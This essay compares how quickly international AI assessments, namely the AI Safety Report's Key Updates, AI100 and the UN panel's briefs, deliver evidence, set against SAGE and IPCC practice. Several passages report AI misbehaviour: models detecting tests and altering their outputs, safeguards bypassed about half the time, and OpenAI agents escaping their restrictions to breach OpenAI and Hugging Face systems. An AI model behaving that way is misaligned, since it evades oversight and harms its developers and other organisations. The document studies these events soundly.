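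Sometimes a change in the numbers is enough to change a decision. The 2026 edition discusses "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a certain precaution if a model reaches a given level of capability. An estimate that is 40% too low does no harm if the model is far below that level, but if the model is close to it, the same error could lead a government to believe that the precaution isn't needed yet.

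The broadest conclusion, about the evidence dilemma, still held after each new model. Bengio presented o3 as an example of the dilemma, and the events of 2026 made it more pressing but did not change it. An official could safely use a year-old edition to understand the problem, but not to decide on access to a particular model.

### A report every five years

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, has a much slower cycle. Grosz and Stone explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that the project started in December 2014 and will assess the field periodically for a century. Its panels reported in September 2016, September 2021 and November 2026. The last two reports were 62 months apart, so even with no publication lag, the evidence in the 2021 report would have been 31 months old for the average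 reader.

AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) took two years from planning to publication. The committee in charge set the questions in summer 2019, the panel of 17 began work in autumn 2020, and the report appeared in September 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months later, and the 2021 report remained AI100's most recent for almost four years after that.

The 2021 panel did discuss the technology that led to ChatGPT. AI100 noted that language models such as GPT-3 could write passages that were often indistinguishable from human work, and saw great potential in interactive chat. But language was only one of eight areas in its survey of advances, alongside robotics, games and finance. The panel also suggested that the dominance of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, might be ending. It thought limits on data and computing power were leading researchers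 back to designing specialised components by hand.

The next panel disagreed. It credited the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, which means building systems with ever more data and computing power, according to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026). The 2021 report had listed mathematical discovery as an open challenge, but the 2026 panel named mathematics as a field that AI was already transforming. A yearly report could have corrected both judgements much sooner, though it might still have made them in 2021, since few people then predicted where AI would be five years later.

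The 2026 panel also expects limits on data and computing power to constrain scaling, though it thinks progress will shift towards models that spend more time reasoning. The record on Epoch AI's index in the same month shows that progress had not slowed, but it does not show which method was responsible. According to Constantin, the panel wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

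One finding did hold for the full five years. In 2021, the panel saw no large effects of AI on the economy as a whole. Its successor still found none in macroeconomic data, even though investment in AI infrastructure had become large enough to support parts of the US economy.

A five-year interval also makes it easier to see which expectations failed. In 2021, AI100 introduced 12 standing questions for later panels to answer again, and asked that year's panel to comment on the 2016 report. The panel found that earlier hopes for rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had not come true. A yearly report might have missed this, because each edition could describe a little progress since the last. The AI Index, an annual report that grew out of AI100, provides more recent figures, and the AI100 committee used it in planning the 2021 study.

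## What do interim reports and Key Updates add?

The International AI Safety Report has published one interim report and two Key Updates to reach governments sooner than its full editions can.

| | Interim report | First Key Update | Second Key Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Scope | The full scope of the first edition | Capabilities and their implications for selected risks | Safeguards and risk management |
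| Length before the references | 90 pages | About 20 pages | About 17 pages |
| Time since the last full edition | No edition existed | 259 days | 300 days |
| How the team chose topics | With a panel of government nominees | By where important new evidence had appeared | As a counterpart to the first update |

### An early version of the whole report

According to Bengio (2024), 75 experts worked for six months on the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The panel helped to set the scope and later commented on the full draft. The report dealt only with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, because these had advanced especially fast. Within that limit it covered a wide range of topics, from how developers train models to 13 kinds of risk, including biological weapons, job losses and copyright.

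Because the interim report covers so many topics, it treats each one briefly. It has about one page on cyberattacks and three on loss of control, compared with seven and eight in the 2026 edition. It also had little outside review. Apart from the contributors, the acknowledgements list only five organisations, all based in Britain, and three individuals. One of the five, the UK AI Safety Institute, also hosted the government team that helped run the project.

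Bengio called the interim report a first attempt that had no doubt missed some evidence and perspectives, and promised to use readers' feedback in the final version. Publishing it therefore added a round of review open to anyone and gave governments a shared text eight months before the final version. The team had grown to 96 experts by the time that version came out, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).

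An interim report is most useful when there is no earlier edition. Once governments have a full report, they need to know what has changed, and an interim report covering every topic again would mostly repeat what they already have. Bengio's team did not publish an interim version of the second edition.

### Why the team introduced Key Updates

Bengio and colleagues justified the first update by the speed of change and by how quickly people get used to new capabilities. In January 2025, reasoning models were new and nobody was sure what they would lead to. By October, millions of people used them every day and hardly noticed them. When people adapt this quickly, they lose track of how fast capabilities are growing. A comparison with the previous report that gives dates can correct this.

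The Chair's office also had a more practical purpose for the update. In PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), Bengio called it "a bridge" to the 2026 edition.

The first update covers risks on which substantial new evidence had emerged since late 2024: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs, and the difficulty of monitoring and controlling AI. This selection is a sensible use of 20 pages, but readers see only the subjects that changed most and may conclude that the rest changed as much.

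The second update covered what developers, researchers and governments were doing about the risks. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), it found that skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time given ten attempts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

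### Who checked the updates

Bengio and colleagues wrote that the first update kept the main report's high standards and expert input, but the acknowledgements suggest a much lighter outside review. The 2026 edition lists 30 civil society organisations and 18 industry reviewers, plus about 70 people who reviewed parts of it informally. The Key Updates have no such lists. Eight people are credited for comments across the updates, five of them in the first, and all eight also informally reviewed the 2026 edition. Per page, the first update had only about a third as many reviewers as the 2026 edition.

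The type of reviewer matters as well as the number. The first update reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had decided to add safeguards to their models. All three companies are on the 2026 edition's list of reviewers, so they could correct mistakes about their own products before publication, but they could also press for kinder wording. A review without companies avoids that pressure but makes the writers rely more on what the companies have already published.

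The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) seems to contradict the acknowledgements by naming four Australian contributors from civil society and industry: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. The department lists the same four names in the same order in its *Second key update* (2025) and its *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), which it dated a year too early. The 2026 edition lists all four organisations as reviewers. Most likely, the department wrote one paragraph about Australia's part in the series and used it on all three pages, which it last revised on the same day in June 2026. The organisations may have commented on an update without credit, but the department's pages are poor evidence that they did.

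The Expert Advisory Panel's role in the Key Updates is also unclear. The UK government's page on the panel, which advises Bengio, describes the full editions and the interim report but not the Key Updates. This leaves open how much of an update the panel must see and whether members can have their dissent noted, as they can in a full edition.

The number of authors is also hard to establish. The press releases for both updates mention more than 100 experts, but that figure is for the whole report. The first update had at least 18 authors, all of whom also worked on the 2026 edition.

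### What happened to the findings

The 2026 edition was the obvious place to correct any serious errors missed in the lighter review. Four findings from the updates can be traced into that edition, and none was withdrawn, though all four changed in wording or emphasis.

The October update presented its two-hour figure for coding tasks as a sign of progress. In February, Bengio and colleagues read the same result more cautiously, as a limitation. They wrote that the best systems managed "only" 50% on such tasks, and gave more prominence to the half-hour figure for reliable completion. But the evidence was from August, and newer models could already handle much longer tasks. Findings copied from an update into a new edition can therefore already be out of date when the edition appears.

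The finding about models recognising tests became stronger between October and February. The first update, in October, said that models may be able to detect a test under certain conditions and change their behaviour, and that most of the evidence came from laboratories. In the full edition in February, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. The press release for the first update, published on PR Newswire, had already gone further than the update itself, saying that models were "increasingly likely" to show that they knew they were being evaluated and to alter their outputs. Officials who read only the press release got the stronger claim almost four months before a full edition supported it.

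The other two findings became less precise. The November update reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most advanced models, more than double the number in early 2025. The summary of the 2026 edition says that 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks during 2025. The November figure covers all companies with a framework, while the later one covers only activity in 2025 and combines new frameworks with updates, so readers can't tell how many were new. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that 12 companies published frameworks in 2025, but according to the November update, only "over half" of the 12 had been announced that year.

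The fourth finding comes from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the "synthetic" flaws, those created for the test, in a large body of software. According to the summary of the 2026 edition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The summary omits the word "synthetic", so a reader could easily think that the system had found three-quarters of the flaws that programmers make by accident, which would be a far more alarming result.

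Both cases probably arose because the writers had to fit a long report into a short summary, and having more than a hundred reviewers did not prevent the problem. The lightly reviewed update was the more exact of the two versions, perhaps because a 20-page text has room for the qualifying word. The sample is too small to show that the updates were as reliable as the full edition, but it gives no sign that they were less reliable.

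### Were the updates too late to be useful?

The most natural criticism of the Key Updates is that governments could have waited for the 2026 edition, which came 111 days after the first update and 70 days after the second. The updates also took up the time of people who were writing the full report, although much of the evidence those people gathered was useful for both.

By 15 October, the evidence in the 2025 edition was 314 days old, and much had changed. Bengio and colleagues reported that, since the start of the year, the best score on a set of research-level mathematics problems had risen from about 10% to about 25%. The best models' success rate at reproducing attacks on real software flaws had risen from below 10% to almost 30%. GPT-5 had found 22 previously unknown flaws, compared with seven for GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model.

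How much the updates gained can be estimated with the measures of evidence age used earlier. Suppose that an update comes out t days after a full edition and has a publication lag of l days. On each of the T − t days that remain before the next edition, it gives readers evidence that is t + L − l days newer than they would otherwise have. Averaged over the whole interval, the saving is:

(T − t)(t + L − l) / T

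If the first update's evidence ran to the end of August, l was 45 days. With T = 370, L = 55 and t = 259, the saving is 111 × 269 / 370, or about 81 days. The first update therefore cut the average evidence age from 240 days to 159 for the subjects it covered.

An update halfway between the editions would have saved about 98 days, so the late date made less difference than one might expect. A late update is useful for fewer days, but it replaces older evidence. A halfway update would also have come out in early August and missed GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month. With the same lag, the second update saved about 59 days.

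These figures assume that everyone who would have opened the 2025 edition also read the updates, but officials who never heard of the updates gained nothing from them. The updates also went out of date. The first update gave the best score on SWE-bench Verified as over 60%, but according to PR Newswire, it had passed 70% by publication day.

There is a strong case for the first update because it covered biological and cyber risks, where newer evidence was most likely to change a decision, and 111 days is a long time to leave such a decision open. The second update is harder to justify. It came out in the last week before the 2026 edition's evidence cutoff, and it concluded that most of the new government frameworks were too recent to judge. Any official could have looked up some of its content, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The result on breaking safeguards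 was more valuable because governments were being asked to rely on them, but it would have fitted into the first update six weeks earlier.

### No update since February 2026

No Key Update appears to have followed the 2026 edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted only two when it revised its pages in June. The team has not published a plan for more updates or a date for the next edition. When the second update came out, Bengio said on PR Newswire that the aim was to "continually provide" timely updates, but this covered only the period before the 2026 edition.

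By 5 December 2026, the 2026 edition had been out for 305 days. Both updates in the previous cycle had appeared by this point. Its evidence is now a year old, and at METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. The edition also predates Claude Mythos Preview, the kind of change that the first update was designed to cover.

The July report from the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It gives governments a newer source than the February edition, but nobody has presented it as a replacement for the Key Updates. Because it is so broad, it has less room for the detailed before-and-after comparisons that made the first update useful.

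## Can a scientific panel assess an incident within weeks?

In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI published an assessment of a security breach 62 days after OpenAI disclosed it. The IPCC gave reviewers only a week less than that to read one draft of one volume. The assessment was timely, but readers had to take more on trust than they would with a slower report, partly because the panel's announcement did not name the people who wrote or checked the assessment.

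### What the General Assembly asked for

The panel's mandate comes from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325. It provides for three kinds of output:

| Output | Wording of the resolution | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" | *Preliminary Report*, 1 July |
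| Thematic briefs | "as it deems necessary" | Brief on losing control of AI agents, 21 September |
| Updates to the General Assembly | "up to twice a year" | Briefing by the co-chairs, 19 June |

The resolution mentions a "summary report including thematic briefs", which could mean that the briefs belong inside the annual report. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its *Preliminary Report* that it could issue briefs in addition to the annual report and planned to do so on pressing issues as they arose. If briefs could only appear in the annual report, the panel could not respond quickly.

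The resolution sets no deadline or review procedure for a brief. It also has no update trigger, which is a condition assessors set in advance that requires them to start a revision once it is met. The panel can therefore act whenever it sees a reason to, but it has to defend its choice of subject each time.

The updates to the Assembly are discussions of the panel's work and contain little new evidence, so they can't replace the briefs. At the first update, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the European Union's delegate pointed out that AI capabilities were changing faster than annual reports could follow, and asked what "rapid response assessments" the panel was considering in between. Bengio had promised occasional briefs in his opening speech, but neither co-chair addressed the question in the closing replies, though they could still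 answer it in writing.

### A first report in 139 days

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United Nations dates the panel's inaugural meeting to 3 March. La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reported on 22 April that the members had then met in person in Madrid. The *Preliminary Report* came out 70 days after that date and 139 days after the members were appointed.

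Bengio told the Assembly that the panel had divided the work among seven groups, and that members had ranked the groups they wanted to join. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, which reduced overlap. After Madrid, a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each of the seven made the urgent decisions. Most members had two or three meetings a week on top of their ordinary jobs.

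The panel also saved time by building on earlier work. Ressa, the other co-chair, said the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report for its synthesis of AI's risks and impacts. This was sensible, but evidence taken from the 2026 edition was at least seven months old by July, and where the two reports agree, the panel's report adds less confirmation than it seems to. The panel also used newer evidence, including company data that Epoch AI had dated 28 May. The gap between its newest evidence and publication was therefore at most 34 days, roughly half that of the 2026 edition.

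The panel probably saved some time on external review. Bengio told the Assembly that it might in future set up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders, which suggests that it had no formal way to do so for the *Preliminary Report*. Any panel member could challenge the wording or refuse to support it. Ressa said that this pushed the text towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The published disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point.

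The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision", and promised to update its report progressively through the year. It also listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and whether existing governance measures work. The panel says its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

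The panel named possible subjects for the briefs, such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. Its first brief was on a different subject, because something more urgent happened three weeks after the report came out.

### From disclosure to brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their restrictions. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing each step. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and published a fuller account on 26 August. The panel released its brief on 21 September, 26 days after the fuller account.

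If the panel had published only annual reports, governments would have waited more than seven months longer for its view, until spring 2027. In the meantime, a government that wanted to change its rules on testing agents would have had to rely on the companies' statements and press coverage.

The panel spent more of the 62 days waiting for the fuller account than on anything it did afterwards. It could have published in early August, but with much less evidence about what had happened. An incident brief therefore depends on how soon the company explains the incident, which the panel can't control.

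By 20 November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel had issued another brief, on what countries need to benefit from AI. That subject changes slowly enough for an annual report, so a thematic brief is not necessarily a rapid one.

### What readers have to accept

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), credits the brief to the whole panel. It does not name any drafters or outside reviewers, or state how many of the 40 members worked on the text. As with all the panel's work, neither the UN nor the secretariat had a say over the findings. This protects the panel from political pressure, but it also means nobody outside the panel had to approve the brief before it came out.

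The panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version". The UN uses this label for documents its editors have not finished editing, so readers should expect some rough wording. Whether any outside expert tested the argument matters far more, and readers can't tell that from the label.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the evidence as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. The resolution asks the panel to synthesise existing research and gives it no power to demand records or question staff, so the panel could not investigate further than the companies and METR had. Hugging Face's account is a useful check because a company whose systems have been breached has little reason to play down the damage, but Hugging Face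 could observe only its own side of the breach. METR's investigation was the main protection against a selective account of what happened inside OpenAI.

The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely or how soon a severe loss of control might be, and it did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. Declining to give a probability was the right choice, because one incident can prove that something is possible but not how often it will happen.

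Its definition of loss of control is easier to misread. The panel uses the term for situations in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The 2026 AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, used a stricter definition, under which people have no clear way to regain control. OpenAI's agents escaped reliable control for a time before people stopped them. An official who read in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and in September that the main conditions for it had come together, could therefore wrongly conclude that one of the two reports was mistaken.

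The press release is bolder than the panel's summary of the brief. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a claim about the whole industry that one breach can't support. The panel also bases this claim on other research into agents that pursue the wrong goals, so readers who want to test it have to check that research too. As with the first Key Update, officials in a hurry are better off reading the summary than the press release.

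The panel promised to post revised versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones on the page, which would let readers see what has changed. On 30 September, the page listed only the 21 September version, and critics were still quoting it on 6 October. The page gives no date for a revision and no indication of what new evidence would prompt one.

### Would a slower report have satisfied the critics?

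Those critics were Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), three researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, writing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They objected to the panel's choice of case, framing and remedies, and to its opacity. Most of their objections would apply equally to a report that had taken two years.

The choice of case has the most to do with speed. Tucker and colleagues asked why the panel had begun with this incident, and why it treated the breach as a problem of AI agents when it could be an ordinary failure of secure design that happened to involve an agent. A brief about a single event can't show whether the event is typical, whereas an annual report could have compared it with other breaches, including some that didn't involve AI. The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern,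 which is a good reason to be cautious about drawing lessons from one incident.

The critics mainly argued that calling the agents' behavior misalignment shifts blame from OpenAI to the model. In their view, the agents did exactly what OpenAI had built them to do. They said the agents took harmful shortcuts because they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it, and only weak or unenforced rules against such shortcuts.

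The panel itself addresses part of this criticism. Its press release describes the immediate lesson as a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices, and the critics quote a passage of its brief that traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". The critics' explanation is also more compatible with the panel's than they suggest. OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to break into another company, and researchers call this gap between what developers want and what their training produces "misalignment". A company can be responsible for both the gap and the poor security that made it dangerous. Distinguishing the two matters for prevention, because stronger barriers would be enough if security were the only problem, but might fail against more capable agents if training keeps producing the wrong goals.

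More time would not have settled this argument. The panel spent more than twice as long on the *Preliminary Report* as passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the brief, yet Salvaggio (2026) made a similar complaint about the report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

Tucker and colleagues made a stronger case about the panel's language. The panel explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand and did not mean to imply humanlike minds. Yet it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. The critics argued that the text agents produce as they work reflects what is plausible given their training and does not prove motives. Whether or not they are right, the panel's statement that agents "willingly" took a risk is hard to reconcile with its disclaimer. A sceptical outside reviewer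 would probably have caught the inconsistency, so a few more weeks might have fixed this fault.

The critics wanted more emphasis on legal liability as a remedy. The panel discussed liability but noted that it is hard to prove what caused a loss, decide what counts as reasonable care and cover damage too large for one firm to pay for. Tucker and colleagues replied that corporate misbehaviour already justifies action, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The panel cannot recommend either course because the resolution limits it to non-prescriptive reports. It presented approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider. A slower report would have had the same limit, though the panel could still have given liability more space.

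Critics had raised the objection about opacity before the brief appeared. A week after the *Preliminary Report* was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. In June, the European Union's delegate had similarly asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest, given that many members have ties to technology companies or AI laboratories. Members must disclose such interests, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. This lack of transparency would be a weakness in any report, but it matters more in a rapid brief because readers who can't check the review process can rely only on the authors' reputation.

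### Emergency advice during COVID-19

The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the UN's leaders on all the sciences, also produces short briefs. Its brief on AI deception, hosted by United Nations University, covers a general danger that could be studied through existing literature, so it offers little guidance on how to assess a new incident.

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a closer comparison. It gives ministers joint scientific advice during a crisis, under guidance that the government published in 2012. SAGE first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020, and by March it was meeting about twice a week. Subgroups of specialists examined the evidence first. In the modelling subgroup, several university teams ran separate models and compared their results before SAGE received a joint view. This gave the advice a kind of peer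 review within days, by people who had just worked on the same question.

SAGE still made serious errors. According to its minutes, it thought on 16 March 2020 that British cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later, it put the doubling time for patients in intensive care at three to four days. Numbers would rise roughly sixfold in a fortnight at the first rate and sixteenfold at the second. SAGE could correct its estimate within a week because it was already due to meet again and new hospital data arrived every day. The UN panel has neither advantage and learns about an incident mainly from what companies publish, but it could set a date to revisit each brief.

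SAGE also shows that secrecy does little to speed up advice. The government did not publish a list of participants until 4 May 2020, and it released the first large batch of minutes on 29 May, more than two months after the first national lockdown began. Publishing the names sooner would not have delayed the advice, so the UN panel could name the drafters and reviewers of each brief on the day it appears.

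## What do climate assessments show about special reports and shorter cycles?

The UN panel's brief on AI agents took about two months. The IPCC's best-known short report took 34 months from request to publication, and since January 2024 governments have been unable to agree on when its next full assessment should appear. The IPCC has been choosing between full assessments and shorter reports for more than thirty years, so its record gives a good idea of the drawbacks of each.

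### How long a cycle takes

In each cycle, one working group writes a volume on physical science, a second on impacts and adaptation, and a third on mitigation (cutting emissions). A synthesis report then combines them. The intervals below are calculated from dates in a *Q&A* on the timetable dispute that Carbon Brief, a British climate news site, published in April 2026.

| Cycle | Start | Physical science volume | Synthesis report | Start to synthesis | Since the last physical science volume |
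|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Aug 1990 | Aug 1990 | 21 months | – |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Dec 1995 | Dec 1995 | 46 months | 64 months |
| Third | Sep 1997 | Jan 2001 | Sep 2001 | 48 months | 61 months |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Feb 2007 | Nov 2007 | 67 months | 73 months |
| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Sep 2013 | Nov 2014 | 79 months | 79 months |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Aug 2021 | Mar 2023 | 89 months | 95 months |
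| Seventh | Jul 2023 | May 2028 (proposed) | Late 2029 | About 77 months | 81 months |

IPCC assessment cycles grew longer as the literature grew. Haiti's delegate warned at a 2025 meeting that the number of documents to assess doubles with each cycle, according to *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose writers follow the IPCC's closed sessions.

Each volume goes through three reviews. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the final draft. Governments then approve the summary line by line, but they only "accept" the full volume, which means they do not negotiate its wording.

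The IPCC published the physical science volume of its sixth cycle on 9 August 2021, covering papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021. This publication lag of 190 days was about three times that of the 2026 AI Safety Report. The long interval between volumes adds more to the age of the evidence than the lag does. If the next volume appears in May 2028, the time since the 2021 cutoff will have averaged almost four years over the interval and reached more than seven. Removing the lag would reduce each figure by only about six months.

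### The special report on 1.5°C

A special report covers one subject but goes through the same reviews and approval as a full volume. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on warming of 1.5°C. The agreement named 1.5°C as a goal to pursue, but researchers had studied it much less than 2°C. The IPCC accepted the invitation in 2016, and governments approved the report's summary in October 2018.

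| | Special report on 1.5°C | Physical science volume, sixth cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agreed the outline | October 2016 | September 2017 |
| Publication | 8 October 2018 | 9 August 2021 |
| Outline to publication | 24 months | 47 months |
| Evidence cutoff | 15 May 2018 | 31 January 2021 |
| Publication lag | 146 days | 190 days |
| Authors and review editors | 91 | 234 |
| Review comments | 42,001 | 78,007 |

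The special report took about half as long, although the pandemic accounts for some of the difference. The narrower question saved time because the authors had far fewer papers to read, but it did not reduce the review workload. Reviewers sent 462 comments for each author or review editor, compared with 333 for the full volume.

IPCC budgets don't include the authors' time because the authors are volunteers. IPCC (2025) budgeted 7.1 million Swiss francs for the seventh cycle's three volumes, most of it for travel by participants from developing countries and economies in transition. Of the 91 people on the special report, 74 were authors, who first met in March 2017, 19 months before publication. If each gave one day a week, the report took roughly 6,000 working days, or more than 25 years of one person's full-time work.

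The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, published in October 2018, changed some governments' climate targets. It described how much worse 2°C would be than 1.5°C, and found that holding warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. A week after publication, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten the country's target, and it wrote net zero by 2050 into law in June 2019. Waiting for the next full assessment would have delayed the findings by almost three years. At the UN climate summit in December 2018, however, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, although none of them had blocked its approval two months before.

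Producing quick reports on single subjects may also have slowed the rest of the IPCC's work. The sixth cycle included two more special reports, on land and on the oceans and ice, and was the longest so far. Carbon Brief notes that IPCC documents attribute its length to both the pandemic and the unprecedented number of reports. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but special reports draw on the same governments, support staff and pool of scientists as the full assessment. The seventh cycle has only one special report, on cities, due in 2027.

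### The dispute over the seventh cycle

In earlier cycles, governments agreed on the report dates within two years of the start. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments still haven't agreed on dates for its three volumes. The main cause is a disagreement about whether all three should be ready for the second global stocktake, a review held every five years of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement. It ends in November 2028 at COP33, that year's UN climate summit.

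| Session | What happened to the timetable |
|---|---|
| Istanbul, January 2024 | Governments set the synthesis report for late 2029 but no dates for the volumes |
| Sofia, July–August 2024 | Talks ran out of time |
| Hangzhou, February 2025 | Governments agreed the outlines and let the search for authors begin, but split over two schedules |
| Lima, October 2025 | A compromise with later approval dates failed; work could continue through 2026 |
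| Bangkok, March 2026 | The subject was missing from the draft agenda; talks ended without a decision |
| Addis Ababa, October 2026 | Delegates cut seven options to four; the chair suspended the session |
| Online, December 2026 | Governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable again |

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three volumes by 2028, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted, and South Africa had strong doubts about the schedule. The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision.

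Supporters of the 2028 date want the stocktake to use the best available science. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors had challenged governments' arguments during the first stocktake. Vanuatu's delegate said that delay would deprive countries of scientific information before important meetings. Australia's delegate pointed out that countries with little climate science of their own rely on IPCC reports to take part in such meetings.

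Opponents' two main arguments are about capacity and the IPCC's purpose. In many developing countries, a few officials coordinate the national review, and Kenya objected that they would face one review after another, sometimes two at once. It called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer". Researchers in poorer countries also find it harder to publish in journals, so a later evidence cutoff would give them more time to get their work into the assessment. As for the IPCC's purpose, India called the stocktake extraneous to the panel, and Saudi Arabia said the panel's mandate was broader than providing input to the stocktake.

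Both sides cite the authors' interests. Joy Pereira, who co-chairs the working group on mitigation, said that too short an interval would prevent a comprehensive assessment, while a longer schedule might cause authors to lose interest. Sweden added that more time means more literature to read. Climate Analytics (2025) put the proposed cycle at about 6.5 years, similar to the last two. The comparison is fair for the cycle as a whole, but the authors would have less time than before. They first met in December 2025, 29 months before the proposed approval of the physical science volume. Their predecessors in the sixth cycle had 38 months, including the pandemic delay.

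The concern about heavy review schedules is therefore real, but it does not explain the whole dispute. In Lima, the co-chairs proposed longer review periods and two months between approval sessions, but the objectors still wanted dates in 2029. Many of the smallest and poorest delegations, which a heavy schedule should hurt most, accepted the compromise. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she also said that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate.

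Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options left after Addis Ababa:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The options differ less than the argument over them suggests. All four deliver the physical science volume before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and none delivers the other two volumes by then. Options 1 and 4 would deliver those two in time for only the final, political phase. The mitigation volume's date differs by ten months between options 1 and 3, which is a small difference in a cycle of more than six years. But a volume that is even a month too late for this stocktake can't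 inform it, and the next one is not until 2033.

The effect of extra time also depends on whether the evidence cutoff moves. In Lima, India suggested keeping the cutoff and loosening the rest of the schedule. That would ease the reviews without giving authors more papers to read, but if the mitigation volume came out ten months later, its evidence would be ten months older at publication. Moving the cutoff by ten months as well would avoid this, but the authors would have to read another ten months of papers.

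On 4 December 2026, the resumed session agreed the 2027 budget. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the timetable will come up again in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because work would continue under very difficult conditions. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that a decision was needed by the end of 2026 to deliver everything in time for the stocktake, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. If he was right, the supporters of 2028 have probably already lost, even though governments never chose a later date.

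The IPCC is also short of money. Its secretariat told governments in March that the panel's trust fund would be empty by the end of 2028 on current trends, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Every option schedules the synthesis report for 2029, after the fund would run out.

### Shorter cycles, more special reports or smaller updates

Meeting the 2028 deadline would have solved the problem for only one stocktake, because a seven-year cycle and a five-year stocktake line up once every 35 years. India said in Bangkok that even if the current volumes were ready in 2027, none from the next cycle could be ready for the 2033 stocktake.

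The IPCC anticipated the mismatch. Bomzan reports that it considered three remedies during the sixth cycle, starting in 2017, but the group it set up to study them deadlocked.

A five-year cycle would match the global stocktake exactly. The IPCC published assessments about every five years in the 1990s, but it had much less literature to review. Today, a five-year cycle would add to a review load that governments already object to and leave scientists little time for research between assessments. There would also be less new evidence to justify each edition.

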